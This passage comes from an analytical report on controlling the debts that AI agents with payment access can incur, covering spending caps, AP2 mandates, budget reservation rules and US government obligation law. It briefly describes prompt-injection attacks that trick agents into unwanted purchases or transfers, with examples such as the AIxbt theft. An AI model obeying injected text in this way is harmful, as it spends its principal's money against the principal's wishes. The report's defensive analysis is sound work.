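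A correct mandate doesn't ensure that the agent makes a good choice. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) shows that an attacker who manipulates what the agent reads can cause a purchase that has valid signatures but isn't what the user wanted. Aviv built a test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available in August 2026. The evidence so far therefore concerns AP2's design and sample code, not its record with real customers.

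### Balance checks and spending limits

Wallet policies work without a mandate. In an x402 payment, an agent requests data from a merchant's server, which replies with a price. The agent obtains a signed payment authorization and repeats the request with the authorization attached. The server then passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that verifies the signature and settles the payment on a blockchain, as Fireblocks explains.

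In the Fireblocks system, the agent never holds the wallet's private key. It must ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks first checks the payment against the company's policy rules. These rules can cap each payment and the hourly or daily total, restrict the recipients, and require a person to approve large payments on a phone. Fireblocks also suggests requiring two people to approve any change to the rules, so that no one can raise a limit alone.

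The agent's software has no spending limit of its own, only the balance check mentioned earlier. If the wallet holds $5,000 and a dishonest website quotes $4,000 for data worth one cent, the payment passes that check. A policy rule with a $1 cap, which Fireblocks gives as an example for small payments, would block it.

A wallet's balance limits how much the agent can pay, but only until somebody adds money. If a company refills the wallet to $5,000 every morning, a compromised agent could spend $35,000 in a week. A daily cap of $200 would reduce that to $1,400. Fireblocks therefore recommends combining a small balance with a cap on spending over a set period.

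Under x402's "upto" scheme, the agent signs a maximum, and the final charge can be any amount up to it. According to Fireblocks' *Facilitator issues*, the merchant's pricing software is responsible for keeping the charge within that maximum. If an agent signs for up to $50 to run a job that should cost $2, the principal should count $50 as exposure until the payment settles. Fireblocks advises companies to prefer payments with an exact price when an agent might have read untrusted text.

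### What payment controls can stop

Prompt injection means hiding instructions for an agent in something it reads, such as a web page. AP2's designers assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and rely on checks that the agent can't change. Fireblocks' policy rules likewise still apply if an attacker takes over the computer running the agent. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions lacks this protection, because the text that deceives the agent can also include an instruction to ignore the limit.

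Controls outside the agent can prevent some common and expensive mistakes.

- A merchant list can stop an agent from buying gift cards for a fraudster.
- A daily cap of $50 stops an agent that is stuck in a loop of 10-cent payments after 500 of them.
- A per-transaction cap of $1,000 blocks payment of a fake $4,000 invoice.

Such a control could also have saved most of Lobstar Wilde's tokens. A $500 limit on each transfer would have allowed the gift of about $300 that the agent seems to have intended, but blocked the transfer of all 52 million tokens. The limit would have had to cover every token in the wallet, since a cap on USDC alone would not have stopped the transfer.

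Anyone who gives an agent money should therefore set these limits, especially for blockchain payments, which nobody can reverse. AP2's documentation goes too far, however, in claiming that enforcing the limits ensures the worst-case financial impact is "strictly bounded". That may be true of what the agent pays under a mandate, but the agent can also incur debts without paying anything.

### Testing the controls against five debts

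Suppose the agent with the $5,000 balance also has a cap of $5,000 on total payments. The table applies the cap to five examples from earlier sections, each starting with the full balance.

| What the agent does | Money that moves when it commits | What the principal may owe later | What happens when payment is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys $10,000 of stock with a margin loan | $5,000 out | The $5,000 loan plus interest, of which $1,000 remains if the stock falls 60% and the broker sells it | The cap leaves no room to meet a margin call |
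| Sells five uncovered calls | $1,000 in | $14,000 beyond the balance if the stock reaches $90, with no upper limit | The broker takes the balance and claims the rest |
| Starts cloud servers | None | $6,531.30 after a day like the DN42 agent's | The cap blocks the charge |
| Reserves computing capacity for 36 months | None | $14,400 | The cap allows 12 payments and blocks the 13th, with $9,600 still owed |
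| Orders laptops on 60-day terms | None | $20,000 | The cap blocks the payment |

The cap doesn't prevent an agent from committing to the servers, the reservation and the laptops, because none of them requires money upfront. One agent could take on all three in about a day. The principal would then owe $40,931.30 while the balance was still $5,000.

The other payment controls are not much more effective. A principal would have good reason to include the cloud provider and the laptop supplier on a list of approved merchants, since both are ordinary businesses. If the supplier isn't on the list, the control blocks the payment on day 72, long after the laptops have arrived. A single-use card stops a seller from charging twice, but it doesn't shorten the contract the agent accepted.

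Requiring a person to approve each payment doesn't catch liabilities that begin without one. An agent can start a server or order on credit without paying at the time, so the person isn't asked. Even when there is a first payment, the approval request may show only the amount due that day. If it also showed the contract's minimum term and total price, the person would be much more likely to notice the full liability.

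AP2 could sometimes catch a debt earlier, because a payment mandate can specify a future payment date. Suppose the laptop supplier requires a mandate for $20,000, payable on day 72, before it accepts an order. The credential provider would compare the $20,000 with the agent's $5,000 limit on the day of the order and refuse, so the company would never owe the money. But a supplier that offers 60-day terms usually sends an invoice instead of requiring a mandate with the order.

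A checkout mandate can also block a purchase in advance, because it lists the items the agent may buy. If the list includes a monthly plan but not a three-year reservation, the seller has to reject the reservation. This only helps if the seller uses AP2. An agent that reserves capacity through a cloud provider's own programming tools may never create a mandate.

### Whether a mandate includes the full debt

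AP2 has no standard limit on the total value of a contract. Its payment limits cover the amount, the number and frequency of payments, the budget, the payment date, and who handles and receives the money. The standard limits for a checkout mandate cover only the merchant and the items. None of these limits covers a minimum term, an exit fee, an automatic renewal or an indemnity.

A budget doesn't necessarily limit the total debt. Suppose a user approves 12 monthly payments of $400 within a budget of $4,800, and the agent signs a 36-month contract. The credential provider stops the payments after a year, just as the payment cap does, but the rest of the debt remains. AP2 doesn't compare the budget with the contract, so the same mandate would also work for a plan that the user could cancel at any time.

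The contract's details could appear in the shop's signed checkout record, whose contents AP2 leaves to other standards. In the sneaker example, the record includes the item, the price, and brief shipping and return policies. A shop could perhaps add a 36-month term, but AP2's standard limits wouldn't give anyone a reason to check it.

AP2 lets developers create new types of limit, so they could add a maximum for the total commitment. A shop or credential provider that didn't recognize the new limit would have to treat the purchase as failing it, rather than ignore the limit. Sellers would also need to state the full commitment accurately, which is difficult when the price depends on future use.

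Some other protocols reduce the problem by making agents pay as they go. With x402, an agent can pay for each request without opening an account that is billed later. The Machine Payments Protocol, created by Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, also supports sessions in which the agent puts money in escrow and draws on it as it uses a service. If the seller stops the service when the escrow runs out, metered use doesn't leave a debt. Mao and colleagues considered this protocol the most mature of the agent payment protocols they examined in early 2026. The crypto company OKX's protocol also covers plan-based payments, which could raise the same questions as any other subscription.

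### When a refused payment becomes a default

If a control blocks a payment that the principal owes, and the principal doesn't pay on time another way, it defaults. The seller may then be entitled to more than the original amount.

Dakota, for example, says that a company can schedule a payment that exceeds an agent's spending limit, and that Dakota refuses the payment only on the due date. The payee goes unpaid, and nobody gets an earlier warning. A company can even schedule a payment before anyone has signed a mandate for it, because Dakota requires the mandate only when the payment is due.

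Dakota has a budget report, still in beta, that counts scheduled payments as well as completed ones. In its sample report, an agent has spent 4,500 this month, has 1,000 scheduled and has 14,500 left. If those figures are dollars, the monthly limit is $20,000, and a $20,000 laptop invoice due this month would put the agent $5,500 over. Software that reads the report could warn the company in time to arrange another way to pay. But the report doesn't set money aside, so another payment could use the remaining budget after the report is read. It also can't count invoices that nobody has scheduled.

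The cost of a default depends on the contract. If the laptop supplier charges 1.5% a month on late invoices, the $20,000 debt grows by $300 a month. The supplier can also stop delivering other goods or sue for the price, and may be able to recover some of its legal costs. In the UK, a business can claim interest on a late commercial debt at 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate, plus a fixed sum of £40 to £100, even if the contract doesn't mention interest.

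Blocking a small payment can cause a large loss. If a cap blocks a deposit to meet a margin call, the broker may sell stock just before the price recovers. One missed payment can also trigger an acceleration clause, which lets the lender demand the full balance immediately. If a cloud provider suspends the principal's account over the agent's unpaid bill, the principal's website may go offline.

Caps also allow payments in the order they arrive, regardless of importance. An agent with a monthly cap of $5,000 might spend $4,700 in the first week on office supplies that could have waited. When a $400 contract payment falls due later that month, only $300 remains, so the cap blocks it.

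Refusing a payment is still the right decision if the seller never delivered the goods or an attacker created the bill, because the principal is better off disputing the bill before paying it. A payment control usually can't distinguish a false bill from a valid debt, so it should send a refused payment to a person, along with the contract and the due date. That person can then dispute the bill, negotiate more time or pay from another account.

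## Controls that limit total exposure

Refusing a payment can leave the principal with an overdue debt, so the check has to happen before the agent commits to anything. An exposure control compares the most a commitment could cost with the budget still available. The basic version reserves budget for the full possible cost when the agent commits, even if nothing is due until much later.

### The reservation rule

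Let *B* be the agent's budget, *P* the money it has paid so far, and *R* the money reserved for commitments that are still open. A program that the agent can't change follows five steps.

1. Before the agent commits to anything, the program works out *W*, the most the act could cost, including any payment due immediately.
2. It allows the act only if *P* + *R* + *W* ≤ *B*.
3. It adds *W* to *R* in the same step as the check.
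4. When the agent pays part of a commitment, the program moves that amount from *R* to *P*.
5. When the commitment ends, the program releases whatever is left of its reservation.

Only step 3 raises *P* + *R*, and step 2 has already confirmed that there is room. The total therefore can't exceed *B*, provided that every *W* is right and the agent has no other way to commit its principal.

The budget *B* is a fixed figure, not the agent's current balance, so selling an option for a $1,000 premium would raise the balance without allowing the agent to take on more exposure.

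The agent's total exposure in the busy week described at the start was $18,600. To see how this rule changes the outcome, suppose the computing provider cuts the agent off when its charges reach $1,000.

| Event | *W* | Paid (*P*) | Reserved (*R*) | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a software contract: $400 now, exit fee of $2,000 | $2,400 | $400 | $2,000 | $2,600 |
| Orders goods on a 30-day invoice | $1,500 | $400 | $3,500 | $1,100 |
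| Starts computing jobs | $1,000 | $400 | $4,500 | $100 |
| Tries to open a position that could lose $4,000 | $4,000 | Refused | | $100 |
| Tries to accept an indemnity with a $10,000 ceiling | $10,000 | Refused | | $100 |
| Pays the computing bill of $700 | | $1,100 | $3,500 | $400 |
| Pays the invoice | | $2,600 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Pays for a second month of software | $400 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

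Paying the invoice only moves $1,500 from *R* to *P*. Paying the computing bill frees $300, the difference between the reservation and the actual charge.

The $2,000 reserved for the software contract covers the cost of ending it but not the $400 due each month it continues, so the program has to check each monthly payment as a new action. The second payment uses up the budget, and somebody must end the contract before the third falls due. If the principal can't be sure this will happen, the program should reserve the full $4,800 at signing, which would leave $200 for everything else.

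The program would also refuse the $10,000 stock purchase, the uncovered calls, the 36-month reservation and the $20,000 of laptops, all of which the payment cap allowed. It would refuse the DN42 agent's servers too, unless quotas and a shutdown timer limited their total cost.

### Why agents sharing a budget must reserve in one step

Suppose two agents share the $5,000 budget and each wants to place a $3,000 order. If both check the budget before either reserves money from it, both orders pass the check and the principal owes $6,000.

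To prevent this, the program must check the budget and make the reservation as one indivisible operation. The second agent's request then waits until the first is complete, when only $2,000 is left. *Pollard* (2026), a system for controlling agents' calls to models and tools, does this in a single database transaction. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes a reservation from a preliminary check, which rejects an impossible request but holds nothing. Dakota's budget report doesn't hold any money either.

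A lost message can also cause the same money to be spent twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the sequence, which works as follows with the $5,000 budget.

1. Agents A and B each receive $2,500, and B spends its share.
2. A sends a $2,500 order, but the seller's reply gets lost.
3. The program waits, assumes that A has failed, and returns A's $2,500 to the budget.
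4. B spends that $2,500 as well.
5. A's original order goes through.

The principal now owes $7,500. Waiting longer before step 3 wouldn't solve the problem, because the program can't distinguish a failed order from one whose confirmation is late. Under Zhu and Wang's approach, the money stays reserved until the seller's system confirms the charge or certifies that it never accepted the order and never will. If neither happens, the money stays reserved permanently.

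*Agent libOS* similarly charges the maximum when the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement. *Pollard* lets reservations expire so a crashed agent doesn't hold budget forever. Its exact guarantee therefore covers only calls that finish before their reservations expire.

Giving each agent its own share avoids the race between them, but the program that divides the budget has to be correct. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that hands work to another gives up part of its allowance. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $5,000 could have given a helper minus $5,000 and ended up with $10,000. The next version fixed this and a fault that let agents keep running after their dollar budget had run out.

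### How far researchers have tested such controls

*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and notes that a single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone catches it. It proposes a budget that a program can hand over but not copy, so code that spends the same budget twice won't compile. The dollar limit still depends on estimating each call's cost correctly.

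*Agent Contracts* (2026) divides a budget among agents, typically keeps back 10–15% for unexpected costs, and returns unused shares to a common pool. Zhu and Wang point out that it checks spending between actions, so one expensive call can exceed the budget before the check runs.

A program can also limit *W* to fit the budget instead of estimating *W*. *MeterRouter* (2026) sets aside the minimum cost of later steps, then converts the remaining money into a limit on the length of a model's next reply. The agent can't overspend on that reply, but the later steps may cost more than the minimum. A purchasing program could similarly reduce an order for 50 chairs to the 30 the budget covers.

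*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to a general exposure control. A program stands between the agent and everything the agent can change. It quotes a reserve for the proposed act, deducts the reserve from a shared ledger in one step, and then issues a token that permits only that act. If the relevant circumstances change before the agent uses the token, the program must quote again or substitute a safer act. The agent never holds the passwords or keys it would need to act directly.

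In Chen's live test, three models proposed changes to a real database, and a low budget prevented any loss. The models differed in how many further proposals they made after a refusal. The lack of losses is encouraging but is weak evidence about debts, because the database tasks included no real payments or commitments to outsiders. A low budget also prevents losses partly by blocking most of what the agent proposes.

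Zhu and Wang checked their design with formal models and with experiments that crashed programs in the middle of a transaction. The design kept spending within the budget in every case they tried, but they had no evidence from real deployments. Their guarantee also requires a gateway that can enforce a maximum charge and that the agent can't bypass. An agent with its own login to a supplier's website could place an order that the ledger never recorded.

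*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes commitments that agents can't break, likewise depends on the payment service to enforce charge limits. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the reservation rule on agents that borrow, sell options and sign commercial contracts with a principal's money.

### The US government's version of the rule

US federal agencies have followed a similar rule for more than a century. Congress gives each agency appropriations, sums it may use for stated purposes, and the Antideficiency Act bars agencies from promising more than they have. The Act's main section in the U.S. Code, headed "Limitations on expending and obligating amounts", covers promises as well as payments.

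The Office of Legal Counsel's *Online Terms of Service Agreements with Open-Ended Indemnification Clauses* (2012) explains that an obligation can be a definite debt or a legal duty that another party's actions could turn into a debt. An indemnity is therefore an obligation from the day an authorized official accepts it. Officials who break the Anti-Deficiency Act face discipline, and those who do so knowingly and willfully can face criminal penalties.

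In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, set out how to count such promises. The Commission had leased offices in four cities. In three of the leases, it agreed to pay a share of the landlord's property taxes, with no upper limit, and to indemnify the landlord against certain losses. GAO found that these clauses broke the Act because no appropriation was certain to cover the resulting costs.

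The Kansas City lease capped the CFTC's share of operating costs at 5% of the base rent. GAO allowed this clause because the CFTC could calculate the maximum at signing. GAO said the CFTC should have recorded that maximum immediately and adjusted it as the actual costs became known, as the reservation rule requires.

In 1995, GAO let the Air Force record only the $231.7 million target price of a missile contract, although the government could have owed $261.9 million. The 2018 opinion overturned such decisions, so an agency in that position must now set aside the extra $30.2 million.

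An agency that counts only payments can promise more than its budget covers. The Corporation for National and Community Service promised education benefits to volunteers who completed the AmeriCorps program, but recorded the cost only as it paid them. In 2002 it expected unusually many volunteers to finish, and its budget couldn't cover the benefits it had promised. GAO concluded that the Corporation should have recorded the full amount when it awarded the grants, because from then on the volunteers' actions determined the cost.

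Agencies once tried to solve the indemnity problem by promising to pay no more than the money they had left when a loss occurred. GAO warned that one large claim could use up an agency's appropriation for the rest of the year. Under the 2018 opinion, the agency would have to record its entire appropriation for such a promise, leaving no money for anything else. An AI agent with $3,600 left that promised to cover losses "up to the remaining balance" would have the same problem.

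The government also has a protection that companies lack. A Commerce Department employee downloaded free images after ticking a box to accept three websites' terms, each with an uncapped indemnity. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that such indemnities are unenforceable against the government, whether or not the employee has authority to make contracts. An authorized employee would still violate the Act by accepting one.

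Federal contracts now state this explicitly. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2013), a supplier can't enforce an indemnity in its standard terms if the indemnity would break the Act. The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, uses its own *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2018), which also covers future fees, penalties, interest and legal costs.

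A private company has to stop its agent from ticking the same box in the first place.

### Encumbrances and approval limits

Many US state and local governments use encumbrance accounting, which applies the reservation rule to ordinary purchases. When a department issues a purchase order for $1,500, the government marks $1,500 of the department's budget as encumbered, and the department can't commit that money again. If the invoice comes to $1,450, the government records that amount as spent and releases the other $50.

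This works well for purchase orders because they state a price. It works less well for a liability that begins without a stated price, such as a server that an agent starts through a cloud provider's programming tools. The accounts will include the server only if something reports it before it starts.

Companies often limit how large a contract each employee may sign, measured by its total value. Under such a policy, a 36-month contract at $400 a month needs approval from someone who can commit $14,400, even if nothing is due at signing. US federal procurement rules have long applied dollar thresholds to a contract's total value, including any options to extend. They also bar agencies from splitting a purchase to stay below a threshold.

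Approval limits apply to each contract separately, so the company also needs a running total of the agent's commitments. Once an agent with a $5,000 limit has signed a $4,000 contract, the company should check the next one against the remaining $1,000.

### When the worst cost is unlimited or unknown

No *W* is large enough to cover the possible loss from an uncovered call or an uncapped indemnity, so the rule can't handle either one. The program has to block the act or send it to a person.

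Chen assigns each kind of act a safer substitute. For an act that binds an outside party, such as a vendor, the substitute is to pause and ask a person. Chen reasons that a monetary loss can in principle be quoted in advance, but that reversing a promise to somebody else cannot be priced in any budget. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends that an agent get explicit approval from its principal before making an irreversible or high-value commitment.

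The person should ask the seller for a cap before approving an unlimited liability, because approval doesn't make the liability smaller. If the person approves a commitment with a known cost of $14,400, the principal should raise *B* by that amount and record the reservation. Otherwise the ledger will understate what the principal could owe, and later checks will be wrong.

When *W* is unknown only because the proposal is unclear, Chen's program finds up to five plausible interpretations and uses the largest reserve that any of them requires. If an agent's request could mean a monthly plan at $400 or an annual plan at $4,800, the program would count $4,800.

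### Why a statistical estimate is not a worst case

Replacing *W* with a figure that is almost always enough would leave some losses uncovered. Clearing houses use such a figure when they set margin. International standards require their initial margin to cover potential losses with at least 99% confidence over the time needed to close a position. With a one-day period, losses could exceed the margin on two or three of the 250 or so trading days in a year. Clearing houses keep further funds, partly contributed by their members, for when a member defaults and its margin is too small, but an agent's principal usually has only its own money to cover a shortfall.

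Chen's reserves are also statistical. The principal chooses an acceptable chance that total losses will ever exceed total reserves, and the program divides that chance among the agent's acts. If the principal accepts a 5% chance over 100 acts, each reserve must be sufficient 99.95% of the time. This limits the chance of a shortfall but not its size.

Rare, large liabilities are especially hard to estimate in this way. Suppose an indemnity has a one in 200 chance of leading to a $20,000 claim. A reserve set to cover losses 99% of the time would be zero, because 99.5% of such indemnities cost nothing. An agent could therefore accept 100 of them with no reserve. If the claims are independent, the chance of at least one claim is 39%, and the maximum total loss is $2 million. At Chen's stricter level of 99.95%, the reserve for each indemnity would be the full $20,000.

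An estimate is better suited to many small costs that are unlikely to rise together, such as model calls, when the principal can afford a modest overrun. *BAGEN* (2026) tests how well agents predict their own remaining costs, and notes that drawing credit provides cash now but creates pressure to repay later. Better predictions would help an agent plan, but a commitment's likely cost is usually well below its worst cost.

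### Other ways to limit the debt

A principal can also limit exposure without calculating *W* for every act. Each of the alternatives works under narrower conditions.

**Prefunding.** If a seller accepts payment only from money already deposited and can't claim anything more, the deposit is the most the principal can lose. Xu describes a system in which one agent deposits payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, and the contract pays a second agent once that agent submits proof that it has done the work. The proof can't show that the work was worth buying, and the deposit doesn't limit liability under any separate agreement between them.

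Fireblocks recommends keeping each agent's money in a separate vault, so that a compromised agent can't reach the others' funds. An attacker can still empty that agent's own vault. Marino and Juels mention that an attacker tricked the agent AIxbt into sending $100,000 of ether. Prefunding doesn't protect the principal from a supplier that sends an invoice later and can sue for payment.

**Lists of permitted acts.** A principal could let an agent buy shares outright and sign monthly plans, but forbid loans, option sales and indemnities. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable format for such rules, in which each act is allowed, denied or referred to a person. The format can also record temporary exceptions and who approved them.

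A list of permitted actions is easy to check, and it excludes unlimited liabilities without requiring an estimate of their size. But a single permitted action can still be too large, and many small ones can add up. An action's name can also be misleading. If the list allows an agent to buy options, five calls that cost $1,000 can turn into a $25,000 share purchase when they expire. Brokers' rules for agents are lists of this kind, and a customer's existing approvals can make them looser than the customer expects.

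**Quotas.** Cloud quotas can limit metered bills, but they have no effect on contracts or trades.

**Liability caps.** A cap in the contract can turn an unlimited liability into one the agent can afford. If a $20-a-month service limits the customer's indemnity to a year's fees, a one-year subscription can cost at most $480, with $240 for the service and $240 for the indemnity. The principal has to check that the cap applies to the indemnity, because many contracts exclude indemnities from their general liability cap.

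A right to cancel reduces *W* only if someone uses it in time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends cancellation periods for high-value commitments, but warns that people can contest or unwind an agreement "only at human speed". If an agent signs 50 contracts overnight, its principal could have 50 cancellation deadlines to meet.

**Limits that sellers know about.** A principal can tell its suppliers in writing that the agent may not order more than $5,000 of goods or sign contracts longer than a month. These notices weaken any claim that the agent had apparent authority to exceed the limits, which is particularly useful while the law is unsettled. According to Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that it is unclear when an AI agent's acts bind the company that deploys it.

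The notice should give exact figures. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent's actual authority includes whatever it reasonably understands to be necessary for its task, even things its instructions don't mention. A notice that the agent may buy "reasonable office supplies" would leave much open to dispute. Even an exact notice has no effect on suppliers that didn't receive it, and each supplier knows only about its own orders.

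**A separate company.** The principal could set up a limited-liability company, put $5,000 into it, and have the agent make contracts only in that company's name. If the agent orders $20,000 of laptops, the company owes $20,000, but the principal normally loses only the $5,000, and the supplier bears the rest.

This protection doesn't apply to debts the owner has personally guaranteed. The owner can also lose it by letting the agent order from the owner's own account or email address, because the supplier may then have a claim against the owner directly.

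Courts occasionally hold owners liable for a company's debts, especially if the owners mixed the company's money with their own or gave the company far too little money for its business. People also remain liable for their own wrongful acts. An owner who told an agent to lie to suppliers about the company's finances couldn't avoid a fraud claim by arguing that the company had signed the contracts.

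**Insurance.** An insurer can pay some of a loss after it happens, but the principal must pay the deductible, anything above the policy's limit, and everything the policy excludes. If a $65,000 copyright claim falls under a policy with a $10,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit, the principal pays $15,000. Business liability policies generally don't cover trading losses or unpaid invoices, and they often exclude liabilities the policyholder accepted by contract, which can include indemnities. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A principal should therefore treat insurance as a possible recovery and leave it out of *W*.

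None of these controls, including the reservation rule, limits claims that nobody agreed to. GAO doesn't count a pending lawsuit as an obligation if the government hasn't accepted the liability, because there is no definite amount to record. Likewise, a company can face a claim it never recorded in its ledger if its agent gives customers false information, as Air Canada's chatbot did. A separate company or an insurance policy may help with such claims.

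### What it costs to reserve for the worst case

The most obvious drawback is that some of the budget sits unused. In the worked example, the program had reserved $4,500 when the agent had paid only $400. An indemnity capped at $4,000 would probably never cost anything, but it would take up most of the $5,000 budget for as long as someone could make a claim, which might be several years. The principal doesn't have to keep that amount in the agent's wallet, but must be able to pay it if a claim arrives.

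*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) describes a program that reserved the maximum charge before each of its 221 requests to AI models and kept the reservation if the final cost was unclear. Confirmed charges came to about 12 cents. Reservations for six unconfirmed requests, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the upper bound to 36 cents.

The program in that study also refused one task because it would have had to reserve about 4 cents, more than its initial allowance of 2.5 cents. A limit can block a good commercial deal in the same way. The 36-month computing reservation would save about $12,300 if the principal used all of it, but an agent with a $5,000 budget could never accept it on its own.

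The budget an agent needs also depends heavily on the kind of work it does. Chen measured the reserve needed to approve half of agents' proposed actions, weighted by the authority each involved, in four settings, including database changes, refunds and airline bookings. The highest figure was 22 times the lowest. A principal who reused a budget from one kind of work for another could therefore refuse nearly every action or allow far too much.

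Errors in reading contracts are more dangerous because they can make the check pass when it should fail. If a program misreads an annual plan as $400 a month with no minimum term, it reserves $400 when the principal owes $4,800. A language model may miss a renewal clause on page 30, and a dishonest seller can write terms intended to mislead it. If the program assumes the worst whenever it is unsure, it will refuse many harmless contracts.

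If an agent often uses a supplier, a person can read the supplier's standard terms once, work out the maximum cost, and let the agent buy only on those terms. Before each purchase, the program must compare the current terms with the approved version and get the person's approval again if the supplier has changed them.
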